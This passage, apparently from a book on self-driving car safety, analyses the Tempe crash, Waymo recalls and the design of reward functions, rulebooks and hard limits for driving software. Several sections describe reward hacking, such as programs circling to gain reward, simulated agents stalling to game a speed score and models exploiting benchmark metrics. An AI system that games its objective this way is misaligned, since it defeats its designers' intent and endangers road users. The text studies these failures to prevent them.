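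The stopping-distance formula shows roughly how much these choices mattered. With half a second's delay and braking at 7 m/s², the Volvo needed about 38 metres to stop. It was about 50 metres from Herzberg when the system first classified her as a bicycle, so a correct prediction at that moment would have left enough room to stop. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and could no longer stop in time. Starting emergency braking then would still have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 31 mph, and the impact energy by over a third.

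The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. A better task list would therefore have dealt with only some of the causes. Relying on the operator was especially hard to defend given the hold on braking, since the system sounded its alert only a fifth of a second before impact.

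After the crash, Uber removed the hold and allowed the system to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. It also made the software keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changed. Uber told investigators that in a simulation of the same crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking about four seconds before the original moment of impact. The developers already knew this case, so the test shows that they fixed this fault but provides little evidence about others.

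A collision in January 2026 gives some idea of how practice has changed. A Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says the child ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If so, the car braked hard for a collision it could not avoid, which Uber's car had been designed not to do. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA and the NTSB have both opened investigations.

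### The officer behind the obstruction

Waymo's hand-signal recall of 19 November raised the practical question of how long an instruction lasts. The recall concerns junctions where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, these accounts suggest that the car stopped correctly, lost sight of the officer and moved off as if the instruction had ended.

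Like the closed-lane recall, this one appears to cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers. The remedy was a software update to make the cars respond better to manual commands. Waymo finished installing it on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing the recall.

Waymo can hardly have overlooked this task, because "follow police" was on the list it adopted in 2017. The car also seems to have recognised both the officer and the gesture, but it lacked a rule, or a learned behaviour, for the seconds afterwards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar fault, in which cars stopped correctly for school buses and then set off too early. An entry in a task set should therefore specify what ends the task as well as what begins it. For the officer, it might read: "After a stop signal, remain stopped until the same officer or a replacement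 signals go, or until the officer has clearly left and normal control has resumed. Losing sight of the officer does not mean the officer has left."

Even this version has gaps, since "clearly left" is hard to define and a car that waits too long will block the junction. Hogan raises further cases in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The person waving the car through a red light may not be an officer, or a real officer may direct the car onto a freeway, where it isn't allowed to go. In the second case, the specification correctly requires the car to obey the officer and to stay inside its ODD, but the car cannot do both.

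### Can a list ever be complete?

Some engineers and regulators want developers to list every situation in advance and test each one. Others prefer to build a system with general driving competence, monitor it on the road and correct what goes wrong. Both approaches appear in law. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on approving automated vehicles, includes a minimum set of traffic scenarios for developers to consider. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that hold these vehicles to at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", which covers situations that nobody has listed.

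The Tempe crash is the best example for those who favor listing situations in advance. Pedestrians commonly cross in the middle of a block, and a developer who watched that road for an afternoon would probably have added this to the list. Developers can test a listed situation on a closed track before anyone gets hurt, whereas monitoring detects it only after it has happened in traffic.

The "rolling roadblock" is a good example for advocates of general competence. A police car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes of a freeway to hold traffic back. Hogan had never heard of this when he first met one in California, but he slowed down and stayed behind, because an officer swerving about with lights on was unlikely to want him to pass. The Waymo that tried to overtake police in November was in the same situation. A longer task list would have helped the Waymo, but Hogan didn't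 need one. He thinks such cases will have to be "encountered and solved as they come", as they are for human drivers.

Long lists are also hard to write at the right level of detail. The 2016 list includes responding to "static obstacles" in the car's path, which covers nearly everything solid. Waymo still had to recall 672 vehicles because they could fail to avoid a pole (NHTSA, 2024) and 1,212 because they could hit chains and gates (NHTSA, 2025). Adding poles, chains and gates to the list would still leave out other objects, such as ropes and scaffolding. A general rule against driving into anything solid is better, provided testers try it on awkward objects.

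Monitoring has its own weaknesses. A fault in shared software affects thousands of cars at once, unlike a mistake by a single human learner. A correction may also fail. Claims Journal reports that most of the school bus violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. Hogan's argument also assumes that the first encounter will do little harm. That was true at the roadblock, because the police managed to hold the car back, but not in Tempe.

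Monitoring can, however, help to estimate how incomplete a list is. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 that he credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a fleet has recorded N unusual events and analysts have sorted them into types. If n₁ of those types have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new type is roughly

n₁/N.

If 200 types occurred only once among 10,000 events, the chance that the next event fits no existing type is about 2%. A fleet that meets 1,000 unusual events a day should then meet about 20 a day that fit no existing type. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, so it fails when the fleet moves to a new city or starts using freeways. It also depends on how finely the analysts sort the events. If they file every officer under "person directing traffic", they will never count "officer hidden by a lorry" as new.

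The evidence favours listing what people can reasonably foresee, including common unlawful behaviour, and treating the list as incomplete. Developers also need cautious default responses for situations not on the list. A default such as "Do not overtake an emergency vehicle that is moving erratically ahead" would have handled the rolling roadblock without mentioning roadblocks. The car must still recognise that a situation is strange, and developers find this ability harder to test than any particular entry on the list.

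### When a task may be left out

Every developer leaves some tasks out, often rightly. A robotaxi, for example, doesn't need to tow a caravan. But rarity alone is a poor reason to exclude a task, because a large fleet meets rare situations often. If each car meets a situation once in ten years, a fleet of 4,488 will meet it more than once a day on average.

A developer can defend an omission if four conditions hold:

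1. The operator can keep the cars away from the situation, or each car can recognise it early enough to respond.
2. The car has a safe response that doesn't require the missing skill, such as waiting or stopping somewhere suitable.
3. That response still works when many cars need it at the same time.
4. Nobody outside the car depends on the car to perform the task.

Parallel parking meets all four conditions, since a robotaxi can choose another place to drop off its passenger. Responding to a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk fails the first on any ordinary street, because the operator can't keep people off the road, and they may step out with almost no warning. Obeying an officer fails the fourth, because a car that stops whenever it sees an officer may be safe for its passenger but could block an ambulance the officer is trying to let through.

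The third condition is easy to miss when engineers test one car at a time. On 20 December 2025, power failures put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. California regulators later asked Waymo about reports of its cars stopping "in traffic lanes or in the middle of intersections" (questions reproduced in Waymo, 2026). Waymo had explained soon after the event that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. The cars passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the requests formed a backlog. Asking for help was reasonable for one car at a broken light, but Waymo had evidently not provided enough staff to handle requests from across the city.

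## Objectives written as numbers

A robotaxi turning left across oncoming traffic can go now, through a small gap, or wait for a larger one. Either choice completes the task, so the task set doesn't determine which is better. Many developers therefore give every outcome a numerical score, and the software picks the actions with the highest expected score.

A *reward function* is the formula that produces the score. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward after each time step, often a tenth of a second. It gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. If r₁ is the reward at the first step and a trip has T steps, the program learns to maximise the average, over many trips, of

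G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

Researchers call G the *return*. Planning software that doesn't learn often minimises a *cost function* instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed, so a badly chosen formula causes similar problems whether or not the software learns.

### Turning a trip into a score

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the usual ingredients of a driving reward into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Developers measure each of these attributes, multiply it by a weight and add up the results:

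r = w₁ × safety + w₂ × progress + w₃ × comfort + w₄ × rules.

The developers of CARLA, a driving simulator that researchers use widely, published an early example in 2017. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give it as

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo.

Here Δd is the progress along the route in metres and Δv the change in speed in km/h. Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1, and Δs and Δo are the changes in how much of the car overlaps the pavement and the opposite lane. The weights determine how much of one term offsets another. Driving entirely onto the pavement loses 2 points, which two metres of progress would offset. A fiftieth of a millimetre of progress would offset the penalty for wrecking the car completely.

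Developers also have to choose how to measure each attribute. According to Abouelazm and colleagues, the simplest safety term subtracts a fixed amount for any collision, so a car loses as much for scraping a bollard at walking pace as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some developers make the penalty grow with the square of the speed. Others also penalise a short *time to collision*, the time left before impact if nobody changes course. In the work Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed, no one strictly enforced speed limits. Developers who included them subtracted points according to how far the car exceeded the limit, so a car could break the limit whenever the reward for saving time exceeded the penalty.

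Knox and colleagues tried writing three attributes themselves and had trouble with each. For progress, they considered the share of the route completed, but a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway would score the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Most passengers would much prefer the second taxi. For legality, the penalties include fines, hours in court and time in prison, which have no common unit. For comfort, a car that brakes late but safely can frighten its passengers even though no sensor records anything wrong.

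Researchers have suggested money as a common unit for weighing outcomes, because governments already put prices on some of them. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which makes a one-in-a-million risk of death worth $11.60. People could at least argue about such a weight in public. In 2021, the researchers knew of nobody who had trained a driving system this way.

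### Rewarding habits instead of results

The study mainly aimed to find faults in reward functions that other researchers had published. The team, from Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including all they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten closely and wrote to the authors for missing details. They devised eight "sanity checks" to judge the reward functions. The final journal version, *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023), treats failing any of the first five as a fault and failing the other three as a warning.

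"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" first checks for unsafe *reward shaping*, which means rewarding behaviour that the designer thinks will lead to good driving, instead of rewarding the results of good driving. It found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications it reviewed, and arguably in two more. Designers rewarded cars for staying near the lane centre, steering straight, overtaking, or not changing lanes. These are reasonable habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

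Designers shape rewards because the real result arrives late. A program that earns points only on reaching the airport has no hint which of its thousands of small actions helped. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a safe way to give such hints. The designer assigns every situation a "potential" Φ, such as minus the remaining distance, and rewards the change in Φ at each step. If Φ is zero wherever a trip can end, these extra rewards add up to −Φ(start) whatever the car does on the way, so they can speed up learning without changing which behaviour scores best. Eight of the ten papers examined closely used shaping, but none offered such a guarantee or clearly separated the hints from the real objective.

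Another check is to compare trips that nearly everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues imagined one car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and another that stays parked. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher score. The table shows the returns for five of the nine.

| What the researchers were training | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
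|---|---|---|---|
| City driving (CARLA's own function) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Driving through a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with traffic lights | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the crowd, the study's appendix prints −516 for the crash, which omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The table uses the value that fits the appendix's final result.)

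In the roundabout function, for example, a collision subtracts 10 points, but the car gains about 5 points every tenth of a second at its best-scoring speed, so it makes up for a crash in a fifth of a second of driving. One of the seven failures is more excusable because the car was being trained for a racing video game.

### The price of a crash

A function that ranks a crash below staying parked may still tolerate far too many crashes. To find out how many, one can ask what chance of success p would make driving and staying parked score the same on average:

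G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

An objective function for a 10 km trip might score success 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −100. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected score when 10p = 100(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This gives p = 10/11, or ten successful trips for every crash. If the crash happens halfway through a trip, driving scores at least as well as staying parked as long as the car crashes no more than once per 105 km. Someone who drove 15,000 km a year at one crash per 105 km would crash nearly three times a week.

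More generally, if staying parked scores 0, the distance per crash at which driving breaks even is

L × (C/S + ½),

where L is the length of the trip, S the score for success and C the penalty for a crash. To demand no more than one crash per million kilometres on the same trip, the developer has to set C at about one million. Few people tuning a formula by hand would think of putting that number next to a 10.

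Knox and colleagues calculated the break-even distance for the two functions that scored parking above a crash. It was 1.02 km per crash for the crowd and 0.11 km for the junction. For comparison, they estimated how often drunk 16- to 17-year-old Americans crash by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. Even the strictest of the nine functions would allow crashes about 2,000 times as often as that estimate.

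These numbers are rough because the police never hear of many minor collisions and the researchers had to assume some trip lengths and speeds. They also left out *discounting*, the common practice of giving later rewards less weight. But a factor of 2,000 leaves room for large errors. More importantly, the study covers published research, most of it in simulators, so it doesn't show what companies use in cars on public roads.

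### Would a large penalty stop the car from ever moving?

One objection to a realistic crash penalty is that a program that is just starting to learn can't learn under it. Suppose the penalty for a crash is a million points and the program crashes on every other trip early in training. It averages about −500,000 points per trip when it drives and 0 when it stays parked, so it learns to stay parked and never gets the practice it needs.

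Something like this happened in *DriveMind* (2025), which compares several ways of training a driving program, including two that penalise collisions and give no reward for progress. With one, the program learned to drive at close to zero speed, and with the other, its best strategy was often to stay still. Neither result is a clean test of the objection, because with no reward for progress even a small penalty would make parking the best choice.

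Knox and colleagues reply that developers can begin with a program that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty in stages. If a successful trip earns 10 points and a crash loses 40, a program that crashes on one trip in five averages zero. A developer could start with a penalty below 40 and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The temporary penalty is a training aid, and the objective stays fixed. This seems right, since how bad a crash is doesn't depend on how well the car currently drives.

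The reply doesn't account for how rare crashes become near the end of training. At one crash per million kilometres, a program that practises on 10,000 trips of 10 km has about a 90% chance of never crashing, and it learns nothing from a penalty that is never applied, however large. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining the collision penalty with a continuous penalty for risky situations, such as a short time to collision. The program could then learn from every trip. The continuous penalty is also a form of shaping, so it needs the same safeguards as a reward for staying in the lane centre.

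### Loopholes, gaps and missing details

A *loophole* is a way to collect reward without doing the job. If a function rewards metres driven towards the destination but subtracts nothing for driving away from it, a car can go round in circles and collect the same reward on every lap. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, probably because the designers had noticed them and changed the weights. They did find a mild one in the racing game, where the cars took worse lines through bends because the function rewarded them for staying in the middle of the track.

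A loophole can also go unnoticed when the score is good. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes simulated road users whose behaviour researchers could steer towards different goals, including a score for speed. An early version got a better speed score by making most of the road users stall. The researchers exposed this by also counting how many had moved less than 0.1 metres in a time step.

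A function can also omit something people care about, and the car will then sacrifice it for any gain elsewhere. For example, if the function rewards progress and ignores comfort, the car may accelerate and brake harshly. Knox and colleagues listed attributes that a complete driving reward should include, such as fuel, vehicle wear, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. All ten functions lacked at least one. This is their most subjective result, because a stricter or looser list would change it.

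The opposite mistake is to count something twice. Suppose a developer penalises both collisions and repair costs. The car then loses points twice for denting its own bumper but only once for injuring a pedestrian. The researchers suggest separate terms for harm to people, harm to other property and repairs to the car.

They also check whether a paper describes the whole problem, including when a trip ends and how heavily the program discounts later rewards. Only one of the ten papers described it thoroughly. These details can matter as much as the weights. The junction function subtracts 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, so a car that stays still loses 1 point if the trip times out after 20 seconds. With a limit of 60 seconds, it would lose 3 points, and the break-even distance would fall from 110 metres per crash to about 47. Similarly, if discounting makes each step of a tenth of a second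 count for 1% less than the one before, a crash 30 seconds away counts for only about 5% of its penalty.

### Tuning the weights until the car looks right

The remaining check concerns how designers choose their weights. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They wrote a formula, trained a program, watched it drive and adjusted the formula until they were satisfied with the driving.

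A self-driving car can behave well in test scenes under very different weights. Suppose a developer gives 50 points for arriving, subtracts 1 for each second of delay and subtracts 100 for a collision, which ends the trip. The longest delay in the tests is a 60-second red light. Waiting and then arriving scores −10 and crashing scores −100, so the car waits. It would have waited with any collision penalty above 10, so the developer learns almost nothing about whether 100 is enough. If the car then goes to a town with a level crossing that closes for three minutes, waiting scores −130 and a collision still scores −100, so the car drives into the barrier.

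In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how well people write rewards. They asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, to write rewards for a small grid game in which a creature has to stay fed. The creature can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

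When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the designers' rewards led to the right behaviour, compared with only 47% when the two were in opposite corners. One designer had given points for being hungry but not thirsty, as a step in the right direction. With the food far away, the best strategy under this reward was to stay by the water and never eat. Most of the designers had made a similar mistake by rating how good each situation was without considering how the points would add up over time.

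Designers can also fit a reward too closely to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen had earlier tried a reward that performed much better than the one they submitted under at least one of three standard algorithms. The experiment used one simple game and gave people an hour, so the percentages don't carry over to professional teams working on cars. But driving has far more situations to score than the game's four, and a developer can't work out the correct answer to compare with.

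One response is to trust a reward formula only in the kinds of scene it was designed for. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the formula as evidence of what the designer wants, and has the machine act cautiously in situations the designer may not have considered. The software in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) works out which objectives would fit the designer's formula so far, then proposes new scenes that would help to distinguish them. The designer revises the weights for those scenes before the car reaches the road. In a simplified lane-merging task, this improved driving in unseen scenes faster than ordinary revision did. The method can propose only scenes its simulator can produce, so a simulator with no level crossings would not have exposed the fault in the example.

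### Reward design since 2021

Researchers have since found new ways to obtain rewards, but all eight checks remain useful. The evidence for this is individual examples and reviews, since the newer sources don't repeat the 2021 count.

Many researchers still write weighted sums by hand. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, reports that they typically combine several objectives into a single number and test only a few handmade versions. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a typical current formula, which rewards distance along the lane and speed, and penalises being away from the lane centre, crashing and leaving the road. Knox and colleagues criticised the kind of shaping used in the lane-centre term, and rewarding both distance and speed largely counts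 the same thing twice. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) proposes ranking the objectives instead of adding them up, which has its own difficulties.

Other researchers have language models write the formula. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), AI agents write reward code for driving tasks, and the researchers define a good reward as one that leads to a high success rate. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods on simulated robots. A language model proposes a reward, the system trains a robot on it, and the model revises the reward based on the results. Robots trained on these rewards often perform much better than those trained on human-written ones. But most of the rewards are still weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights, so the process is still trial and error, though much faster.

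A system can score well on a numerical objective and still behave badly. One simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Of 67 programs trained to walk or crawl, nine reached at least three quarters of the benchmark's full score, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The study had only two raters, both co-authors, but a robot scripted to hop facing backwards also got comparable scores.

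*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually train large driving models first to copy recorded human driving and then refine them. Copying gives the model a competent start, which largely answers the objection that a heavy crash penalty would keep it parked. Developers still need an objective, because in this first stage the model minimises the gap between its path and the human's, and two paths can be equally close to the human's even if one involves needless hard braking. Small errors also build up once the model is driving, and the recordings contain few examples of how to recover.

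For the second stage, some developers use human preferences, so that nobody has to choose weights for comfort or progress. They collect pairs of possible paths for the same scene, with one marked as better, and train the model to make the better one more likely. A common method minimises

−log σ(β(a − b))

for each pair. Here a is how much likelier the preferred path has become since the start of this stage, on a logarithmic scale, and b is the same for the rejected path. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect.

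Preferences help with qualities that are hard to write down, such as whether a car gives way at a natural moment. But each comparison records only which of two paths is better, not by how much. If every rater prefers braking to hitting a cyclist and a smooth stop to a jerky one, the two preferences look equally strong in the data. Developers therefore still need the break-even calculation, and they need another source for the size of the crash penalty. Knox and colleagues point out that nobody can compare a learned reward with the true objective of driving, because nobody has written that objective down, so the checks are one of the few ways to test the reward.

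Scores based on human ratings can have loopholes too. One benchmark built on Waymo's driving data scores a model's path by comparing it with up to three paths that people rated. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two ways a model could exploit this score during training. The benchmark compares positions only at 3 and 5 seconds, so the path can wander in between. It also counts only the best match, so the model can learn to imitate whichever highly rated path is easiest. The researchers changed the training reward to compare positions at every second from 1 to 5 and to combine all the rated paths with fixed weights. They kept the original score for the final evaluation.

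Many developers use a benchmark's score as the reward. According to Yang and colleagues, the usual score combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress, and an extended version adds traffic lights and driving direction. It therefore has fewer gaps than the reward functions of 2021, although it still omits fuel and wear. The survey also reports that developers usually tune the weights by hand and don't always publish how they combine the parts, and that the total may rise because the model has exploited an easy component.

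In some "safety-gated" benchmarks, a serious failure such as a collision cancels the points for everything else. A crash then scores no better than staying parked, but the penalty for crashing can still be very small. Suppose a score is 0 after a collision and is otherwise the average of progress and comfort, each from 0 to 1. A car that never moves is perfectly comfortable and scores 0.5, while a perfect drive scores 1. A model that crashed in 49% of the test scenes and drove perfectly in the rest would average 0.51 and outscore one that never moved.

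## Priorities and hard limits among objectives

A reward function is usually a *weighted sum* of goals, so a large enough gain on one goal can make up for a loss on any other, including safety. Developers can combine goals in two other ways, and a single car may use all three.

In a *ranking*, the software compares two options on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only if they tie, so a lower rule never overrides a higher one. Mathematicians call this *lexicographic* order because dictionaries sort words the same way, by first letter and then by second. A *hard limit* removes every option that breaches it before the software compares the rest, so no goal can override it.

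A ranking and a hard limit can lead to different decisions when every option is bad. Suppose a car has stopped on a level crossing behind a stopped school bus, with traffic close behind it and a train coming. If the developers made "never pass a stopped school bus" a hard limit, the car has no permitted way off the track. If they instead ranked that rule just below avoiding collisions, the car can creep around the bus.

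### The school bus recall

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because the vehicles could drive past stopped school buses. Texas, like other US states, requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals.

Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. This goal is sensible, since a robotaxi shouldn't block a bus that is trying to pull out. But Waymo explains in its recall report to NHTSA that a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

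The goal predated the fault, which appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025 that most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and the software began to infer that the cars were in the way during these stops. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company installed a fix on all the affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It linked the fault to no collisions and to 12 citations, all from 25 September to 14 November.

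A school bus with its stop arm out isn't trying to go anywhere, so a car that waits for it is hardly impeding it. Waymo could have written that exception into the goal or corrected the prediction. The remedy it describes is a change of priority, after which the system no longer puts moving out of the way above "appropriately remaining stationary" for the bus. The report mentions other improvements around school buses but doesn't say whether Waymo also revised the prediction method. (Waymo later gave a wrong order of goals as one possible cause when its cars entered closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area.)

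Waymo also pointed out that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. This is only partly reassuring, because a bus can hide a child from all the car's sensors until the child steps out. The rule to stay stopped protects children the car cannot yet see.

### How a new prediction can reverse a decision

This example uses invented numbers and does not describe Waymo's software. A developer uses a weighted sum with a penalty of 10 points for impeding a priority vehicle and 4 points for passing a stopped school bus. If the software estimates the probability that waiting will impede a priority vehicle as p, waiting has an expected penalty of 10p and passing has a penalty of 4. The car therefore waits as long as p is below 0.4.

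With the old prediction method, p is 0.05 and the car waits. A new method raises p to 0.6 and the car goes, although nobody has changed the weights.

| How the developer combines the goals | p = 0.05 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Wait (0.5 against 4) | Go (6 against 4) |
| Ranking with the bus rule on top | Wait | Wait |
| Ranking with the impeding rule on top | Go | Go |
| Hard limit on passing the bus | Wait | Wait |

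If the bus rule ranks first, changing p, the predicted probability of impeding something, can't change the decision. With a weighted sum, the developer would have to recheck the balance between goals after every such change. But ranking the goals in the wrong order is worse than using a weighted sum here, because the car would pass the bus to avoid even a 5% chance of impeding something.

A developer can also make a weighted sum behave like a ranking by spreading the weights far apart. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) describes a method that shrinks the weights of lower rules until they are negligible beside those of higher ones. Fixed weights reproduce a ranking only if the total penalty from lower rules has a known maximum. In the example, raising the penalty for passing the bus from 4 to 11 would be enough if only one vehicle might be impeded, since that penalty can never exceed 10. It would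 not be enough for two vehicles, since a 0.6 chance of impeding each gives an expected penalty of 12.

Waymo hasn't published how its software combined the two goals. The word "prioritize" in its report suggests a ranking, but a weighted sum could have produced the same sequence of events. So could a ranking that put the impeding rule first but applied it only once the software judged that the car was in the way.

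### Violations after the remedy

The violations continued after the update. GovTech's *Waymo Taxis Recalled After Passing School Bus Stop Signs* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents. Five came after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that it had updated the software. In one, a student was still in the road. Waymo did not finish updating its vehicles until 17 November, so some of the cars involved in these five incidents may not have had the fix yet. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined because it believed its fixes were sufficient.

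NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, well after the update. An empty Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus, then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus. The car's goals may have been in the right order this time, but even a top-ranked school bus rule stops applying once the software registers the bus as having no active signals.

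NHTSA has not yet decided whether the remedy worked. On 6 November 2026 it opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will use the query to assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the query replaces the investigation NHTSA began in October 2025, and that the agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. The NTSB, which is investigating separately, had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March.

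Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because schools close for much of the summer and many violations, including the first known case in September 2025, never lead to a citation. A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which would supply the denominator (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Without the causes of the later incidents, nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can tell whether the new priority failed or the cars had other faults around school buses.

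### Rulebooks

A self-driving car has many goals, which are harder to rank than two. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described a method they used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. It uses a *rulebook*, which is a set of rules with a priority order that may be incomplete.

Each rule is a formula that measures how badly an outcome violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the formula could be the time the car spends above the limit. For harm to people, the researchers suggest the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. Unlike a fixed collision penalty, this measure favors hard braking even when the car can't avoid a crash.

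Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-priority rule less. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car approaching an obstacle in its lane.

| What the car does | Stays blocked | Leaves its lane | Comes too close to the obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
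| Squeezes past within its lane | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| Crosses the line to pass | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| Crosses the line and swings wider | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Their rulebook puts "do not stay blocked" at the top and "keep the path short" at the bottom. "Stay in lane" and "keep clear of obstacles" sit between them, with neither ranked above the other. Under this rulebook, any way of passing is better than stopping, and a modest swing across the line is better than a wide one. But the rulebook doesn't settle whether the car should squeeze past or cross the line, because each option breaks one of the two middle rules and neither leaves the car blocked. If developers rank lane keeping above clearance, the car squeezes past, and if they rank clearance higher, it crosses the line. The researchers got both results when they tested the two orders with nuTonomy's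 planning software.

This is a *partial order*, which deliberately leaves some pairs of objectives unranked. A regulator could fix the few priorities that matter most and let companies decide the rest, or adapt them to local driving customs. Some pairs are also hard to rank. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of protecting property and protecting animals. Another is obeying the speed limit and keeping up with traffic on a highway where the limit is 65 mph but most people drive at 80, since either may raise the risk of a crash.

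A car on the road has to act even when its rulebook leaves some rules unranked. Developers can always extend the rulebook into a complete ranking without contradicting its existing priorities, but usually in more than one way. Six rules with no order among them have 720 possible rankings. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reduces the number of choices by sorting rules into classes of equal priority and ranking only the classes.

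Censi and colleagues also identified three changes to a rulebook that preserve every earlier preference between outcomes. Developers can add a priority between two unranked rules, merge two rules of equal rank, or add a new rule at the bottom. Adding a rule anywhere else may reverse decisions they have already tested. For instance, a rule to pull over after a crash needs to rank below the rule against moving while someone may be under the car.

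The rulebooks in nuTonomy's cars had about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that fully covering the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen priority groups. They regarded only the top priority, human safety, as settled.

In one simulated test by Censi and colleagues, the car's behaviour depends on how its developers rank collisions. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. It can't stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and hits the other vehicle more slowly. If the developers give priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, it stays in its own lane and hits harder, which protects the company from blame but puts the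 people in both vehicles at greater risk. Censi and colleagues concluded that regulators, not engineers, should set such priorities, after public debate.

### A hard limit on following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, researchers at the driving technology company Mobileye, proposed the best-known hard limits for driving, called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). They required that a car never cause a crash and that it leave enough room for other people's reasonable mistakes. They didn't require that it never be in a crash, because a car with traffic on every side can't prevent someone from driving into it.

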